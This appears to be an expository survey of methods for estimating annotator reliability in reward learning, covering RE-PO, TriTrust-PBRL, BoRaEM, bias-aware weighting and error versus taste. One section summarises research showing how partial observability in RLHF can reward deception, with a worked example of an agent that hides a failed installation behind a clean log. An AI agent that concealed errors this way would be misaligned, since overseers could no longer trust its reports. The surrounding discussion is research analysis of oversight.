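| Loss | Mistral-7B, standard | Mistral-7B, smoothed | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, smoothed | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
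|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat label smoothing in six of them. This is decent evidence that estimating an error rate helps. Unlike label smoothing, RE-PO also gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability, which may explain some of the difference between the two methods.

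The 7.0-point gain, for DPO on Mistral-7B, depends on the starting reliability and how fast it changes. The researchers tried seven other combinations, varying one of the two values at a time, and the gains ranged from 1.6 to 4.9 points. They used the best combination for their main results and evaluated it on the same benchmark, so some of the 7.0 points probably come from that selection.

The labels with the lowest w include some plain mistakes. One prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses give the right number, 13, and a short explanation, but the one labeled as preferred goes on to invent and answer further questions, some of them wrongly. RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% probability of being correct.

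#### 227 annotators

MultiPref records who supplied each label, so Cao and colleagues could estimate a separate reliability for each of its 227 annotators. The length-corrected win rate rose from 28.8% with ordinary DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO on Mistral-7B, and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama-3-8B. The gains were almost as large, at 2.7 and 4.1 points, when a different language model judged the responses.

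These results come from real annotators, but they don't show that telling the annotators apart helped. The baseline is ordinary DPO, which has no error rate, and RE-PO had produced gains of similar size on the other datasets with one virtual annotator. Comparing separate reliabilities with a single shared reliability on MultiPref would isolate the benefit of separating them.

Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones, regardless of the starting value. Reliabilities can be high even though annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the dataset's pairs, because the flip model can explain a split vote by nearly equal scores for the two responses instead of by annotator mistakes. The low reliabilities could belong to careless annotators or to people with unusual tastes, and RE-PO cannot distinguish them.

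#### The assumption behind the recovery theorem

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the language model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that for every pair, its p equals the probability that an annotator who made no errors would prefer the response. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and that the probabilities aren't all 0.5.

Suppose that, on every pair, one response has a true probability of 0.8 of being correct, and an annotator has a reliability of 0.9. The annotator picks that response 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. Starting from an estimated reliability of 0.5, the updates raise the estimate to 0.64, then 0.73, then 0.78, until it settles at 0.9. The theorem guarantees the same outcome from any starting value between 0 and 1.

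Developers who had a perfectly calibrated model would hardly need annotators, because the model would already supply the answers as probabilities. Assuming such a model also removes the sign ambiguity, which returns when preferences and reliabilities have to be learned together.

In practice, the starting reliability determines whether RE-PO initially treats annotators as mostly right or mostly wrong. When DPO begins, the model being trained is identical to the original, so every p is 0.5 and every w equals the starting reliability of 0.9. RE-PO therefore starts, as Crowd-BT did, by assuming that annotators are usually right. Cao and colleagues concede that with a badly misaligned initial model, RE-PO could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

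The RE-PO paper also tests how well the method recovers reliabilities when the model isn't perfectly calibrated. The experiment uses GPT-4o's preferences as the correct answers, copies a dataset to represent one or two annotators, and adds increasing amounts of random error. RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true values. But the flip model assumes random error, so the test provides little evidence about how RE-PO handles annotators who share a bias.

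#### Weighting by consensus

In the 2026 conference paper *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate how reliable the annotators are, infer the correct labels, and then give more weight in training to pairs on which annotators agree. They report that this method outperforms widely used alternatives on alignment benchmarks.

The second adjustment makes sense if disagreement indicates a doubtful label, but Huang and colleagues note that people may disagree because they have different standards. Five annotators who split 3–2 over the necklace responses would count for less than five who agreed about something else, even if nobody had made a mistake. The trained model would learn most from the questions people already agree on.

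### Signed coefficients with a neural reward

RE-PO uses the flip model. Hosseini and colleagues use the scaled model in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training agents in simulated control tasks. The method trains a neural network to compute a reward for each clip, and at the same time learns each annotator's rationality coefficient, β_k. Training raises β_k if the annotator picks the clip with the higher reward more often than the model predicted, and lowers it if they pick that clip less often.

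Three additions keep the training stable. The method divides all the coefficients by the one with the largest absolute value, which fixes their scale. It also multiplies each annotator's effect on the reward by a further weight proportional to the size of the coefficient, so annotators who answer at random lose influence faster. Finally, it updates the reward and the coefficients through separate losses, so that changes in this weight don't distort the estimated coefficients.

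#### Which way is up

The scaled model's sign ambiguity matters in a control task, because learning the reversed reward trains a robot to do the opposite of what people wanted.

TriTrust-PBRL deals with this by starting with a reward of zero for every clip and equal positive coefficients for all annotators. Reward gaps are then zero, so the first update doesn't change the coefficients and weights everyone's answers equally. If most of the informative annotators are accurate, that update moves the reward in the right direction. Annotators who agree with the learned reward keep positive coefficients, and those who consistently disagree with it develop negative ones.

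The study tested this with groups of four simulated annotators, running each group 200 times. The table shows how often the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward, the study's threshold for clearly pointing in the right direction.

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three accurate, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three accurate, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
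| One accurate, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reversed annotators, the method consistently learned the reverse of the true reward and gave the one accurate annotator a negative coefficient. In a larger test with ten annotators, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when accurate annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Annotators who answered at random affected the results much less.

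These simulations were favourable in that the learned reward had the same mathematical form as the true one, with only 16 unknown parameters. What the model learned from one annotator's clips therefore carried over easily to clips that only another annotator had labelled.

#### When annotators share no comparisons

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that unlimited data determine the reward and the coefficients, apart from an added constant, a common scale and the sign, if the annotators with nonzero coefficients meet two conditions. First, a chain of their comparisons must connect every clip to every other. Second, a chain of shared comparisons must connect the annotators to one another. Two annotators are directly linked if they have judged the same pair of clips and those clips have different rewards.

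To see why overlap matters, suppose Ruth and Carl judge separate sets of clips. Flipping the signs of Carl's coefficient and of the rewards for all his clips changes none of the predicted answers. So even if we know Ruth is accurate, we can't tell from the comparisons whether Carl is accurate or reversed.

In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, no two annotators judged the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. The only link between the annotators' data is the single network that supplies every reward, since changing it to fit Ruth's answers also changes its predictions for Carl's clips. They state that this link helps with training but doesn't guarantee that the coefficients are identifiable. Most language-model data also lack that guarantee, because developers usually collect one label per comparison.

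#### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues simulated all the annotators in their control tasks too, with coefficients of 1, 0 or −1. In one set of experiments, three of four annotators were accurate and one was reversed. On a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, agents trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained directly on the true reward. Agents trained with PEBBLE, a standard method that pools all the answers, almost never succeeded. Agents trained with RIME, a method designed to detect individual wrong labels, succeeded about half as often as those trained with TriTrust-PBRL.

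A pooled model should eventually get the ranking right in this setting, because the three accurate annotators outnumber the reversed one. If the reward gap is 0.4, an accurate annotator picks the better clip 60% of the time and the reversed one picks it 40% of the time, for an average of 55%. That is half the accurate annotators' margin over 50%, so the model needs about four times as many comparisons to identify the better clip with the same confidence. PEBBLE's failure therefore shows how much reversed answers hurt learning when comparisons are limited, but it doesn't show that pooling would learn the wrong ranking in this setting if given enough comparisons.

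If the model can identify an annotator whose answers are reversed, it can flip those answers and learn from them. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, training on answers from two accurate and three random annotators produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random annotators with a reversed one raised the score to 533. The advantage appeared in three of the four matched pairs of groups and disappeared with more data. Each group was run only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

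The TriTrust-PBRL paper also compared the scaled model with a flip model on the walking task, using two accurate annotators, two random ones and one reversed one. The full version of TriTrust-PBRL scored about 950. The flip model, with the same reward network, levelled off near 850 and later fell to about 700.

The same experiment suggests that the scaled model's better result came more from the training method than from the model itself. Without the extra weight that reduces the influence of random annotators, the scaled model levelled off at about 550, well below the flip model. The simulated annotators also followed the scaled model, which gave it an advantage. Jin and colleagues' ranking simulations also gave the scaled model an advantage, yet the two models had performed almost equally there.

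#### Anchoring the direction with trusted data

*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related model. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the model learns a neural reward together with each annotator's expertise, which multiplies the reward gap and can vary with the situation. Czempin and colleagues' main experiments assume that no annotator gives reversed answers, so they don't allow negative expertise coefficients. They also use a trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

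Developers can use trusted comparisons, like gold questions, to determine the direction of the reward, but they must still decide whose answers to trust when people want different things.

### Real crowds and added spammers

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested error models on large sets of comparisons made by real people, although its method, BoRaEM, scores a fixed list of items instead of training a neural reward model. BoRaEM fits the scaled model by EM. Its hidden quantities are mathematical devices rather than correct answers, and they replace the logistic curve with a quadratic one at each step, which makes the updates easy to calculate.

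If d_i is the score of the option that annotator k chose in comparison i minus the score of the other option, the update is

β_k = (sum of d_i) / (2 × sum of κ_i d_i²).

The weight κ_i is tanh(x/2)/(2x), where x is the current β_k times d_i, and it equals ¼ when x is 0. Suppose an annotator makes four comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better option three times. The first sum is 2. Starting from β_k = 0, the update gives 2/(2 × 4 × ¼) = 1. The next two updates give 1.08 and 1.10, close to the best-fitting value of log 3 (about 1.099).

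The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly on two real datasets. The first is FaceAge, in which 4,091 annotators made 250,249 comparisons of photographs, judging which person was older. The people's actual ages determined the correct answers. The second is the reading-difficulty data from 2013.

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
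| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT (flip model) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Earlier scaled model | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM (scaled model) | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating each annotator's reliability raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. BoRaEM's main advantage there was speed. It took under 7 seconds, compared with 83 for the earlier scaled model and 138 for Crowd-BT. On the reading data, the gains reached two points, and the flip model did best.

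The small gain on FaceAge may be due to screening. The dataset's collectors had already removed annotators who failed gold questions about faces with large age differences, so the model had few bad annotators left to discount. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers, who chose at random, always picked the same side or gave reversed answers, until they made up 44% of all annotators. The plain Bradley–Terry ranking became much less accurate, while the scaled models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

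## Error that varies with the question, 2022–2026

Most of the methods that brought reliability estimates back into reward learning give each annotator one number. Liu and colleagues call this restrictive, because a person's reliability can vary with the type of prompt. For example, an annotator might judge tone well but have no training in mathematics. When the better response has a reward higher by 1, she picks it 90% of the time if the responses differ in tone and 50% of the time if they differ in the correctness of a proof. Her rationality coefficient is therefore log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for tone and 0 for proofs. If she judges equal numbers of each, a single coefficient would be about 0.85, which undervalues her judgments of tone and treats her guesses about proofs as evidence.

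The obvious repair is to let the coefficient depend on the question as well as the annotator:

P(k prefers a to b on prompt x) = σ(β_k(x, a, b) × (r(a) − r(b))).

If d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, each comparison contributes a gradient of size β × σ(−β × d) that increases d. When the scores are equal, the gradient is β/2, which is 1.1 for a judgment of tone and 0 for a judgment of a proof, whereas the single coefficient would give 0.42 for both. Because β also appears inside σ, the gradient shrinks more slowly with a low β as the gap between the scores grows. At a gap of 4, it is 0.0003 for a coefficient of 2.2 and 0.06 for a coefficient of 0.5. Lowering β is therefore not quite the same as giving a comparison less weight, since it also implies that the difference in reward must be large if very noisy annotators mostly choose the same response.

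Deciding how to estimate β is harder. If β can take any value on any question, the comparisons determine only its product with the reward gap, so a hard question about a large difference looks the same as an easy question about a small one. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to restrict β, by fitting one value for each type of context or by predicting it from the annotator's background. Other researchers have looked for evidence about β outside the comparisons.

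### Fitting β on a task with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues let β differ between kinds of feedback. In their simulations on a grid of coloured cells, a robot infers which of 1,000 candidate reward functions matches what a person wants, using the person's demonstrations, comparisons or decisions to stop the robot. The candidates fix the scale of the rewards, so a change in β can't be offset by rescaling them.

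When the simulated people were very noisy, assuming a β of 1 led to much worse inferences than using the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Under the true reward, the probability that a person picks an option that is worse by 2 is 0.27 if β is 0.5, 0.12 if β is 1, and 0.00005 if β is 5, so at the highest value a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. A β that is too low mostly leaves the robot less certain than it could be, and if the person never errs, the true reward is still among the best-fitting ones. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a β that is more likely to be too low than too high.

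That advice works better for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In one experiment, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for every type of feedback underrated the comparisons, so it asked for the wrong kind of feedback and learned less.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving each simulated person four known reward functions, collecting five pieces of feedback on each, and choosing the β that made this feedback most likely. The fitted values worked about as well as the true ones. The method requires the person to act sincerely on a reward somebody else has supplied, and the researchers admit that they favoured simplicity over practicality. For proofs, a developer could use pairs that mathematicians have already checked. For the tone of a condolence letter, there is only a written standard and no known reward, so the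 calibration would measure how well annotators follow the standard.

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, whom no positive β describes correctly. When the feedback was demonstrations, fitting β still helped with short-sighted people and with people who attended only to an experience's most intense moments. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The fitted β varied little between rewards for short-sighted people, so a calibration on known rewards carried over to the unknown one, but it varied a lot for optimists. Where fitting helped, it treated the bias as noise, which is wrong but better than treating it as intention. Even then, the results were often much worse than those of a robot that knew the exact bias.

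In a study with seven people, the researchers added slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference to what it learned from comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

### Specialists

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) made β a function of both the annotator and the question. It simulated four annotators, each with expertise centred on a different point in the space of possible comparisons. An annotator's β was highest at that point and decreased with distance from it. Some comparisons, such as those between clips from different domains, lay outside every annotator's expertise.

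They trained agents on two simulated control tasks with PEBBLE, which pools all answers. On the walking task, the average score over five runs was 259 when each comparison went to a random annotator and 890 when it went to the annotator with the highest coefficient for it. On the pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Choosing pairs of similar clips, so that both were more likely to fall in one annotator's field, raised the walking score slightly to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580. Similar clips are easier to judge, but comparing them often gives the reward model less information.

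The experiment gives an idea of how useful it would be to know each annotator's expertise, because the system received the true coefficients. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can observe these directly in real people. They suggest estimating expertise from how much an annotator's answers vary on similar questions, or training a second network to predict it, but say their first attempts suggest this is hard. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of expertise, because an annotator who always prefers the longer proof is perfectly consistent but not necessarily an expert.

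### Signs that a question is hard

Reward models often reward length or agreement with the user more than factual correctness. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, attribute this to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. They adjust the Bradley–Terry formula according to how closely an annotator's answer is expected to match what the annotator really values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this method as setting β by the estimated difficulty of the question, using signals such as clicks and time spent, or a model's prediction of difficulty.

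This could make a reward model give more weight to facts. For example, each pair might contain a short correct response and a long wrong one. On easy questions, annotators can check the facts, and 88% choose the correct response. On hard questions they can't, and only 30% do. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 59%, and a pooled reward model fits a reward gap of 0.36. If β is 1 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the hard ones, the fitted gap rises to about 1.8. The reward model learns to favor correctness mostly from the easy questions and applies this to the hard ones.

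The example depends on the network treating the two kinds of question as similar and on the difficulty estimate. The signals used to estimate difficulty can be misleading. An annotator who spends ten minutes on a pair may be confused or looking up the facts.

Singhal and colleagues tested their approach where annotators were likely to be unreliable, and report that the learned preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods. They say the method can be combined with existing training, including DPO, and can complement asking annotators only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant or relying mainly on AI feedback.

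### A language model that looks for bias

Horter and colleagues object that a hard question isn't reason enough to distrust an answer. They use the Linda problem, from a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It asks whether Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. A correct answer is unusually valuable, but a β based on difficulty would discount it along with the wrong ones.

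They therefore set β by the response the annotator chose:

β = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, CogBias, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A D of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05.

CogBias covers 29 biases in about 29,000 multiple-choice questions. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who usually favoured the biased answer. They used these comparisons to train a reward model based on Mistral-7B, then trained Mistral-7B to score well on that reward model. Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training, and the table shows the results afterwards.

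| Correct to biased comparisons per question | β fixed at 1 | β set by suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Arithmetic explains much of this. If a question's scores depended only on its own comparisons, at a ratio of 1 to 3 the correct answer would score higher exactly when its coefficient was more than three times the coefficient on the biased choices. No fixed β meets that condition, and at 1 to 3 the model did equally badly with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At 1 to 1, the correct answer would need only the higher coefficient, so it would score higher whenever the language model judged the biased answer to be more biased than the correct one. The language model got this right on 82.2% of validation pairs, close to the trained model's 82.7% on the test questions.

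So the trained model appears to have learned the judge's opinions, and the results for individual biases support this. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but a comparison with a model trained directly on the judge's choices would be more revealing.

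For some biases, the judge's scores consistently pointed the wrong way, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. They also used labelled answers to choose θ and k. These labelled examples serve the same purpose as gold questions in crowdsourcing.

A smaller experiment compared ways of setting β on BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight biases, with ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as the judge. Accuracy was 9.9% with β fixed at 1, 9.4% when β depended only on whether the question invited bias, and 54.6% when it depended only on the chosen response. A β that depends only on the question is the same for all four comparisons, so the three biased ones must outweigh the fourth. These results are weak evidence against Singhal and colleagues' approach, because it needs easy questions for the model to learn from and every question in BRU invites bias.

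### When every comparison leans the same way

In all of Horter and colleagues' experiments, some comparisons favoured the correct answer, but real annotators may share a bias across a whole topic. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness of generated responses and found that it strongly biased annotators' judgments of factual accuracy. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human preference scores makes a model's writing disproportionately assertive.

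Suppose an accurate, cautious response is better than a wrong, assertive one by a reward gap of 1, but assertiveness pulls every annotator by 2 the other way. Each annotator picks the accurate response with probability σ(1 − 2), or 27%. If all the comparisons on the topic are like this, the best-fitting gaps are:

| Treatment of the comparisons | Fitted gap, accurate minus assertive |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | −1 |
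| β = 1, each comparison at a tenth of the weight | −1 |
| β = 0.5 | −2 |
| β = 0.1 | −10 |
| β = 1, with a bias term of 2 towards assertiveness | +1 |

Lowering β never changes the sign of the learned gap, and with enough training it makes the error larger. Developers stop training long before the gap reaches −10, however. When the scores start out equal, comparisons with a β of 0.1 initially change them only a tenth as much as comparisons with a β of 1, so after a short run the gap will be small, though still negative. Comparisons with a β of 0 have no effect, and the scores depend on what the network has learned from other topics. That may be an improvement if annotators judged those topics well, but if assertiveness misled them there too, the reward model has no better judgments to learn from.

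Only the bias term, which resembles the one in FactorBT, recovers the right answer. But developers would need to know how strong the pull is as well as which feature causes it. The comparisons determine only that the gap minus the pull is −1, so a gap of 1 with a pull of 2 fits them as well as a gap of −1 with no pull. Developers could measure the pull on questions with known answers by rewriting the same content in more and less assertive styles, but they would then have to assume that the pull is equally strong on questions nobody has checked.

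Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt the flip model instead. They separate what the annotator intends from outside factors that flip the recorded preference, and let the probability of a flip vary by comparison. In principle, an answer with a flip probability above ½ then counts as evidence for the opposite preference, rather than just counting for less. In the example, a flip probability of 1 would restore the correct gap, but the same votes fit a flip probability of 0 and a gap of −1 equally well.

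### Modelling what annotators believe

One way to correct for annotator error is to work out why annotators chose as they did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. It models the annotator as Boltzmann-rational about her beliefs. She averages the reward over what may have happened and tends to choose the option with the higher average. Her choice can therefore be sensible given what she saw and still favour the worse behaviour.

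For example, suppose two software agents both fail to install a program. One reports the error, and the other hides it and shows a clean log. The reward is 0 for a reported failure, 2 for a successful installation and −1 for a hidden failure. An annotator who sees the clean log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, so she expects a reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. With a β of 1, she prefers the clean log to the reported failure 85% of the time. An ordinary reward model gives the hidden failure a score 1.7 higher than the honest report, and training on that score would teach the agent to hide its errors.

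Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce deception, overjustification, or both. Deception means that the system makes its performance look better than it is, and overjustification means that it goes out of its way to make a good impression.

A developer who knows the annotator's beliefs can recover the correct ranking in the installation example. Suppose other comparisons, where annotators saw everything, have shown that a success is worth 2 more than a reported failure. The hidden failure's reward h must then satisfy 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × h = 1.7, which gives h = −1. The reward model learns that hiding the error is worse than reporting it, even though the annotator usually preferred the agent that hid it. No positive value of β could produce this ranking.

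The answer is very sensitive to the assumed belief, however:

| Assumed chance that a clean log means success | Inferred reward for a hidden failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | −4 |
| 90% (correct) | −1 |
| 85% | 0 |
| 80% | +0.5 |

A ten-percentage-point error is enough to make the hidden failure look better than the honest report. Without comparisons that show what a success is worth, the developer has one equation with two unknown rewards, even with a perfect account of the annotator's beliefs.

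Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the theory of such belief models and characterise when the annotator's values remain ambiguous. Because an exact model of someone's beliefs is hard to obtain, they introduce a weaker requirement called belief model covering. They also tentatively propose using the internal representations of large pretrained models adapted for the purpose. Their work concerns beliefs about what an AI system did, but the same reasoning would apply to an annotator with a false belief about the world, such as that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa. If a developer knew about that belief, the annotator's vote for Zuma would be evidence that she wants correct answers, but a dataset of comparisons usually contains only the vote.

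## Telling error from taste in the same data

One annotator may choose a response naming Jacob Zuma because of a false belief, while another may choose a short response as a matter of taste. Both choices leave the same record of one response chosen and one rejected. Reliability methods and personal reward models overlap in how they interpret such records, because the scaled model behind several reliability methods is itself a simple personal reward model.

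In the scaled model, annotator k prefers a to b with probability σ(β_k (r(a) − r(b))). If we define a personal reward r_k(a) = β_k r(a), the probability becomes

σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate reward for each person. It is also a low-rank personal reward with a single feature, where r is the feature and β_k is annotator k's weight on it. Shejole and colleagues use this structure to analyse their fitting method. In the table of every annotator's reward for every item, each annotator's row is a multiple of the same list.

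The flip model can also be read in two ways. Shejole and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with reward r and one with reward −r. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 may report the wrong answer 10% of the time or want the opposite of what the others want 10% of the time.

A model of bias can also be read as a model of taste. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, a 2024 model in which an evaluator adds a personal amount θ_k to the score of every item in one group. The evaluator's effective reward is r(a) + θ_k g(a), where g(a) is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. This is a personal reward with two features. Most people would call θ_k a bias if the items are job applicants and the group is men, but it could just as well be a taste if the items are chatbot responses and the group is long ones.

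### A dissenter among four annotators

Suppose four annotators compare many pairs of responses that are equally useful but differ in length. Three of them choose the long response 80% of the time, and the fourth, Nora, chooses the short one 80% of the time. The scaled model fits these choices exactly with a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the long response and coefficients of 1, 1, 1 and −1. Personal rewards fit them exactly too, with a gap of 1.39 for three annotators and −1.39 for Nora. The two accounts predict the same probability for every answer, so more comparisons of this kind can't favour either. (The sign ambiguity adds a third account, in which Nora is the only accurate annotator.)

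The accounts lead to different chatbots. Suppose the original language model wrote long and short responses equally often, and the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from it has a weight of 1. The trained model then writes a long response with probability σ(gap). The table shows the result for four ways of using the same comparisons.

| Treatment of Nora's answers | Reward gap, long minus short | Long responses for the other three | Long responses for Nora |
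|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled with the rest | 0.62 | 65% | 65% |
| Error, so reversed | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Taste, with a model for each person | 1.39, or −1.39 for Nora | 80% | 20% |
| Taste, with one model for the average reward | 0.69 | 67% | 67% |

If Nora misread the instructions and keeps marking the response she likes less, reversing her votes is the right correction, and she gets the long responses she meant to choose. But if she likes short responses, the same reversal makes the chatbot give her long ones.

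A more consistent dissenter can change what everyone gets. Suppose Nora chose the short response 99.6% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −4. Treating this as error still gives a gap of 1.39 in favour of long responses. Treating it as taste and averaging the four personal rewards gives a gap of −0.35, so a shared chatbot would now favour short ones. (The average treats her consistency as a sign that she cares more, which is a further assumption.)

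Hosseini and colleagues simulated three accurate annotators and one who gave reversed answers. The learned coefficients, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged about 0.84 for the accurate annotators and −0.84 for the reversed one. They call such an annotator adversarial, as do Shejole and colleagues. The word fits the simulation, because the researchers programmed the annotator to reverse its answers. But we can't infer a real annotator's motive from a coefficient of −0.84.

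A coefficient near zero does not show that an annotator is careless, either. When Hosseini and colleagues made the fourth annotator reverse only some of her answers at random, her coefficient was near zero or slightly positive. An annotator who disagreed with the majority on half of all topics and agreed on the other half could get a similar coefficient, and would then lose most of her influence on every topic.

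Other kinds of comparisons would narrow the possibilities. If Nora presses the wrong button every time, she will also choose gibberish over sense and wrong sums over right ones. If she disagrees with the others only about length, a model with two features will fit her answers better than a single negative coefficient will. But telling the two cases apart this way depends on assuming that nobody wants gibberish, and it doesn't show whether she likes short responses or is just in a hurry.

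### Why behaviour can't settle it

Nora's case is an instance of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. It contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A planner and a reward explain the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

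Even then, every possible reward fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces the observed policy. Some explanations require no understanding of the person at all:

- Nora wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- Nora wants exactly what she does, slips included, and always succeeds.
- Nora wants to avoid everything she does and always fails.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. By that measure, the three explanations above are about as simple as possible, since a few lines of code can build each one from the policy. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, which negates the reward and pairs it with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. This adds little more than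 a minus sign to the program. The two accounts of Nora, r with a coefficient of −1 and −r with a coefficient of 1, are such a pair.

Parts of the argument are less secure. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only languages that can express operations like negation briefly. They also offer only informal support for their claim that sensible explanations are complex. They note, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine, and that a full account of a person would have to include many such details. But the mirror-image result, which matters most for annotators, doesn't depend on that claim.

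They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They observe that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They also consider it promising to start with a noisily rational planner and adapt it to fit systematic errors. This starting point has the same function as the positive starting coefficients in crowdsourcing.

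Other methods also get around the result by making assumptions. Crowdsourcing models assume that most annotators are right. Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences from routes to a cafe, allowed for false beliefs and temptation but not for every possible bias. Ghosal and colleagues measured people's errors on tasks with a known reward, then assumed that people err in the same way when pursuing their own. Assumptions like these often make the problem solvable, so the result is no reason to stop inferring preferences. However, they can also determine in advance whether a disagreement counts as error or taste. For example, a model that assumes the majority is right must treat Nora's consistent dissent as error, while one that gives everyone a personal reward and a rationality coefficient of 1 must treat it as taste.

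### Labels without a settled preference

It is also possible that Nora has no settled preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In a 1964 study of political attitudes, people's answers to the same question months apart were often barely correlated. Other studies found that people form preferences on the spot, so that describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

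The researchers looked for this in annotation data from PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 21 language models, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is so far above the overall rate that the more consistent half of the annotators must have supplied most of the pairs.

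In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. These pairs were selected for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common such answers are overall.

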